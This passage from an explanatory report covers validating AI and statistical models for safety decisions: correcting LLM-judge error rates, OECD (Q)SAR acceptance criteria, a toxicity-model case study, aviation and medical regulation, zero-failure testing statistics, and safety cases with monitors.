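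Suppose the limit is 11% and the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers. People have labelled another 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 100 unsafe. On these, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Then t′ is 13.25% and the threshold is 11.8%, so the model fails. If the developer had known the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, the threshold would be 12.7%, and the model would pass. The corrected estimate of 9.3% is below the limit in both cases, but the human-labelled set is too small to rule out a true rate of 11%.

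Feng and colleagues also worked out when the judge is worth using at all. With a large judge-labelled set, their test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test on the human labels alone only if

(s − f)² > [ t²·s(1 − s)/R + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the true unsafe rate. If R is 10% in the example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.68. The developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the 1,000 human labels directly, however many answers the judge has labelled. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the figures are 0.79 and 0.22, and the judge helps considerably.

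Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the unsafe rate in the human-labelled set and uses the judge only to adjust it. In the example, people found 10% of the 1,000 answers unsafe. The judge flagged 12.5% of those answers but 12% of the large set, which suggests that the large set is slightly safer. Subtracting 0.6 of that difference, a fraction chosen to reduce random error, gives 10 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 9.7%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method usually performed better than their own test, but their test shows which of the judge's errors is causing the difficulty.

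Feng and colleagues describe their 5% error limit as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem allows additional error that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is very small. The test also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets.

### Validating a judge on the outputs it will see

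A developer can use these results to check a judge before relying on it.

1. Fix the judge's exact version, the policy, the prompt and the program that reads the verdict. Count malformed outputs as failures instead of dropping them.
2. Sample answers from the model under test, in the languages and on the topics it will meet in use. If the developer plans to test the model with hostile requests, include answers to those as a separate group.
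3. Include answers that the judge passed. A random sample is simplest. If unsafe answers are rare, take separate samples of flagged and passed answers, then weight each group by its real share before calculating sensitivity and specificity.
4. Have at least two people label the answers under the same written policy without seeing the judge's verdicts. Report their agreement with each other, corrected for chance. If they can't agree, clarify the policy before blaming the judge.
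5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for each model, language and type of harm. An average over English violence and Telugu financial advice describes neither.
6. Run the same prompts again, then reword the policy, remove it, and change one of its rules. Verdicts should stay the same after rewording and change where the new rule requires it. If removing an unusual policy makes no difference, the judge probably isn't applying it.
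7. Correct the flagged rate and give an interval. Compare the result with an estimate from the human labels alone, to find out whether the judge has added anything.

As with monitors, a developer who compares several judges or prompts should choose among them using one set of human labels and test the selected judge or prompt on a separate set. The developer also needs new labels after updating the model under test, because a new style of refusal can change the judge's specificity even if the judge stays the same.

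## Criteria for accepting a result in a safety assessment

An LLM judge can do well in validation and still give the wrong verdict on the answer that matters. Chemical regulators had the same problem with (quantitative) structure–activity relationships, or (Q)SARs, which are models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. After an OECD committee agreed on principles for validating these models in 2004, regulators found that a valid model could still produce predictions they couldn't accept. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has separate checks for the model and for each prediction. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) is the second edition.

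### Valid models and acceptable predictions

A regulator first checks the model against five principles. The model should have a defined endpoint (the measured property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of fit and accuracy, and, if possible, an explanation that connects its predictions to known biology.

A deep network can satisfy these principles even though nobody can interpret its parameters. The principle about algorithms is meant to let others reproduce a prediction, which they can do by running the same version of the network on the same input. If a company keeps the details of its algorithm secret, each authority decides whether that is enough.

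A prediction then has to meet four conditions.

1. The input is correct. It must represent the actual substance, prepared in the same way as the training chemicals. A product with two main constituents and an impurity may need three predictions.
2. The substance is within the model's applicability domain. If it is clearly outside, the regulator should normally stop there, unless the user has a good justification, such as a laboratory test that is technically impossible.
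3. The prediction is reliable. The regulator checks whether the model gives the same output again, how accurate it is overall and on similar chemicals, and whether the prediction makes biological sense. For example, chemicals that bind to proteins can cause skin allergies. If a model predicts that such a chemical is harmless to skin, the user has to explain why.
4. The outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose. The model must predict the property that the regulation is about, and the prediction must settle the question. Suppose a decision depends on whether a chemical's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 mg per litre. A prediction of 0.09 with high uncertainty doesn't settle it.

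The check on similar chemicals is the most useful part of the third condition, because it measures the model's errors near the chemical being assessed. It is more informative when those similar chemicals were not in the training data. It can also support a prediction outside the formal domain, if new experiments show that the model does well on such chemicals.

Each condition has several elements, and the regulator rates the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high. If the user has not documented an element, its uncertainty counts as high by default. In general, a prediction is acceptable if the most important elements all have low or medium uncertainty. The OECD sets no numerical pass marks, because scientists haven't agreed on any and the right level depends on the purpose. Two regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same prediction, but their records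 would show where they disagreed.

### A deep-learning model for reproductive toxicity

*Multi-task deep learning models for mechanism-based prediction of developmental and reproductive toxicity* (Ahn, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the conditions work in practice. It describes networks trained to predict the results of 23 laboratory tests from a chemical's structure. The tests come from ToxCast, a US Environmental Protection Agency screening programme, and each relates to a biological process involved in reproduction or development. A majority vote over the 23 predictions gives one verdict per chemical.

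The researchers compared these verdicts with the known effects of 91 reference chemicals, 75 of them toxic and 16 not. One chemical fell outside the applicability domain for every test, which left 90. The model's F1 score was 0.68, where

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of toxic chemicals the model correctly flagged, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of harmless chemicals it wrongly flagged. A program that labelled every chemical toxic would be useless, yet its F1 score on the full set would be 150/166, or 0.90. A high F1 score therefore proves little when most of the chemicals are toxic, and a score of 0.68 can't show that the model is informative either.

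An F1 of 0.68 on this set means that the model missed between 28 and 36 of the 75 toxic chemicals, however it classified the harmless ones. Even if it missed only 28, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share it catches is about 74%. The sample is therefore large enough to show that the model misses at least a quarter of toxic chemicals like these.

With only 16 harmless chemicals, the test set is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the model had correctly passed all 16, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Only five of these chemicals are included to test for effects on female fertility, and even with all five correct, the false-alarm rate for those effects could be up to 45%.

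The proportion of toxic chemicals also affects how far a result can be trusted. Suppose the model caught 40 of the 75 toxic chemicals and wrongly flagged 3 of the 16 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 0.68. About 93% of the chemicals it flagged would be toxic. If a company then screened 1,000 chemicals, 100 of them toxic, and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 53 toxic chemicals and wrongly flag about 169 harmless ones. Only 24% of the flagged chemicals would be toxic. Of the 778 chemicals it passed, 47 would be toxic, so a "harmless" result would lower the chance that a chemical is toxic only from 10% to 6%.

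A company that wants to use the model for a new chemical would have difficulty with all four conditions. The researchers removed salts, ionic mixtures and compounds containing metals from the training data, so the model has no proper input for many industrial chemicals. They excluded a reference chemical only if it was outside the domain for all 23 tests, so a verdict could rest on votes from just a few tests. An assessor should ask how many tests counted.

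The vote makes the verdict less reliable. Nine of the 23 tests concern steroid hormones, so a chemical that disrupted all nine but nothing else would be classed as harmless by 14 votes to 9, even though hormone disruption alone can damage fertility. For five of the 23 tests, the predictions were also not clearly better than those of models trained on shuffled labels. Ahn and colleagues kept these tests because they cover relevant biology.

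As for fitness for purpose, the model predicts activity in laboratory tests, not harm to a fetus or to fertility. The paper's abstract overstates the external test result by saying it confirmed the model's reliability. The discussion more carefully recommends using the model to decide which chemicals to investigate first, rather than to make final negative decisions. That seems right, because a prediction of toxicity can justify testing a chemical sooner, but the test is still needed when the model predicts no harm.

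### Combining several models

People who doubt one model often consult others, but then they have to combine the predictions. Van Dijk, Agalliadou and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for chemical hazard assessments under "Safe and Sustainable by Design"*, used models from six software platforms to compare bisphenol A, a chemical with recognised hazards, with two possible replacements. They combined the predictions by majority vote, by averaging, or by taking the most hazardous one. Whether one of the replacements, bisphenol AP, was classed as bioaccumulative (likely to build up in living things) depended on which rule they used.

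In a made-up example, five models predict how many times more concentrated a chemical becomes in fish than in the surrounding water. Their predictions are 400, 700, 1,200, 1,900 and 6,800, and the regulator's limit is 2,000.

| Rule | Combined result | Bioaccumulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 5 below the limit | No |
| Average | 2,200 | Yes |
| Most hazardous prediction | 6,800 | Yes |

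Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every case and that assessors should state which one they used. Assessors should also require that the rule be chosen before anyone runs the models, so that a company can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Taking the most hazardous prediction makes sense when a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, but it produces many more false alarms as models are added. If ten independent models each wrongly flag 10% of harmless chemicals, this rule will wrongly flag about 65% of them.

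Models may agree because they share a mistake. Two of the four bioaccumulation models on the VEGA platform are new versions of models from another platform, EPI Suite. Including both versions would have counted the same models twice, so the researchers left out the EPI Suite ones. OECD accepts that agreement can lower uncertainty, but only when the models are independent and have different weaknesses. For example, if two models both lack data on fluorinated chemicals, their agreement about a fluorinated chemical doesn't make the result more certain.

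When the predictions are for different ingredients of one product, the right way to combine them depends on the property being predicted. A trace impurity barely affects how well a product dissolves, but one mutagenic impurity can make the whole product mutagenic, so averaging the predictions would hide the danger.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has advised companies to file a record for each prediction and another for the reasoning that combines the predictions. The OECD added a standard form for combined results in its second edition.

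### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Aviation regulators approve whole systems because nobody can review each output during a landing. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a developer should define the system's purpose and operating limits, show how it selected and labelled the data, and supply test results for normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. The developer should also link those results to the safety assessment and plan how to detect declining performance in service. EASA warns that a person supervising the system needs training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

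Under EASA's approach, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if someone verifies every output fully and independently. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The idea of model influence in FDA's 2025 draft guidance leads to much the same result.

Drug regulators have a more specific rule for impurities that might damage DNA. According to the OECD, the international guideline ICH M7 calls for two types of model, one built from experts' rules and one built statistically from data. A deep network could only be the second type, so its prediction alone would not be enough, however accurate. In the UK, the Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* notes that assessors generally weigh predictions together with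 experimental data.

Few of these documents are binding. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its technical guidance, which extends to systems that operate with no person present. In its September paper, EASA still describes both documents as proposals.

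| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, in force since August 2024, with duties that apply in stages |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, published in November 2025 |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance, open for comments until August 2026 |
| OECD framework | Guidance, which each authority decides how to apply |
| ICH M7 | International guideline on impurities in medicines |
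| FDA's guidance on AI evidence about drugs | Non-binding draft, published in 2025 |
| Joint FDA and European principles | Voluntary, issued in January 2026 |

Even without binding AI rules, developers are subject to existing safety law, such as the FDA's equivalence requirement for some updated medical devices.

### What a test without failures can show

Regulators want more evidence where an error would do more harm, but testing can only demonstrate failure rates down to a certain level. If a model fails with probability p in each case, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is

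(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 representative cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. The table shows how many cases a developer needs for other limits.

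| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last row is realistic. Engineers design large passenger aircraft so that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly three billion hours. A simulator can run far more cases, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

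A model that meets the limit can also fail such a test by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a model with a failure rate far below the limit or a larger test that allows some failures.

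The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 images, but these showed only 79 runways. If a detector made no errors on such a set and the images were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.14%. But if it always succeeded or always failed on a given runway, there would effectively be only 79 cases, and the limit would be 3.7%. The actual limit would be somewhere between these two values.

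The test cases must also represent the conditions of use. If 1% of landings face a low sun, a representative set of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 successes rule out only a failure rate above 9.5% in that light. An airport whose runway faces the setting sun would need its own tests. The results describe the network that was tested, so after an update the developer needs new tests or a proof that the new version stays close enough to the old one.

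### Monitors and independent evidence in a safety case

If testing the model alone can't show that its failure rate is low enough, a developer can add a monitor and try to show that the residual hazard (the rate of failures that the monitor misses) is low enough.

If the model fails in at most 0.1% of cases and the monitor misses at most 10% of those failures, the undetected rate is at most 0.01%. To support the 10% figure with 95% confidence, the developer needs 29 model failures, all of which the monitor catches. (Since either limit could be wrong, the confidence in the combined result is only about 90%.)

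If a model fails once in 1,000 cases, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 cases. Testing 30,000 cases without an undetected failure would demonstrate the 0.01% rate directly. The monitor therefore makes the system safer, but it doesn't greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate that safety unless the developer can collect realistic failures in some other way.

A second source of information can help more if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera system and a satellite positioning system each give a wrong runway position once in 1,000 landings. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong once in a million landings. If the satellite system is wrong in 1% of the landings where the camera system fails, both are wrong once in 100,000 landings, which is ten times as often. Fog affects cameras but not satellite positioning, but an error in a shared airport map could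 affect both. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of shared causes of failure and not accept a figure obtained only by multiplying the two error rates.

A safety case brings these pieces together, and a standard checklist can't replace it. According to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles quoted by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, detailed requirements cannot be given for making the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers therefore have to write an argument for their own project. DNV, which sells assurance services, says such arguments connect each claim to evidence and assumptions that others can check. A simplified case for a runway detector might look like this.

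| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the detector only in approved conditions | Tests of the position and weather checks | No instrument measures fog |
| Errors are rare in those conditions | Tests on runways absent from the training data | Too few runways, or a shortcut that works on all of them |
| The system notices most errors | The share of real errors that the monitor and satellite check catch | Both checks miss the same errors |
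| The aircraft is safe when the system rejects a position | Simulator and flight tests of aborted landings | Rejections that come too late |
| The evidence still applies after a year in service | Incident records, drift alarms and tests of each update | Nobody is responsible for acting on an alarm |

The last column is the most useful to an assessor. If the evidence doesn't address a problem listed there, the claim beside it is unsupported, however many test results the developer provides. To rule out a shortcut, for example, the developer needs tests on altered images, not just attribution maps.

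### Reaching a decision

Before seeing the result, the assessor should write down the decision it will support, the harm a wrong answer would do in each direction, the other evidence available, and the highest acceptable error rate. An assessor who sees the result first may be tempted to set the standard at whatever the model achieved. After recording these, the assessor can work through five checks.

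1. Confirm the input, the model version and the settings. If any is wrong, correct it and run the model again.
2. Compare the predicted quantity with the one the decision needs. If they don't match, reject the result for this purpose.
3. Check whether the case is within the approved conditions or applicability domain, and whether any monitor has flagged it. If there is a problem, look for other evidence.
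4. Find the model's error rate on similar cases that were not in the training data, and use the upper confidence limit rather than the observed rate. If the limit is too high, add a safeguard or look for other evidence.
5. See whether every plausible value of the output would lead to the same decision. If not, the result can't settle the question.

These checks lead to one of four decisions.

| Decision | When to choose it | What to record |
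|---|---|---|
| Accept | The result passes every check | The question, input, model version, output and its uncertainty, test evidence, and who decided |
| Accept with conditions | The result is good enough only within certain limits or with a safeguard | The same, plus each condition, who enforces it, and what would end the acceptance |
| Seek other evidence | The result might be right, but the evidence can't settle the question | The check that failed, what evidence would resolve it, and what happens in the meantime |
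| Reject | The result is about the wrong property, or the evidence shows that the model is too inaccurate | The reason, and whether it applies to this result, this use or the whole model |

FDA's draft guidance offers similar choices when the evidence for a model is insufficient. A company can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or give up the proposed use.

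A condition for accepting a result works only if it can be enforced. The Mayo Clinic's range check for its artery model enforces its condition automatically, whereas an instruction such as "use with caution" would not have stopped any scans.

Nobody should treat the result as a pass while the assessor looks for other evidence. In the earlier example of an LLM judge, the estimated unsafe rate was below the limit, but people had labelled too few answers for the model to pass. The developer should delay the release until people have labelled enough answers for the test to give a clear result.

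An assessor can also reach different decisions about the same model for different uses. With all three monitors running, Dario and colleagues' runway detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images it accepted, so an assessor should reject it for guiding a landing. The assessor could still allow it on test flights if the pilots land without it and its output goes only to a recorder.
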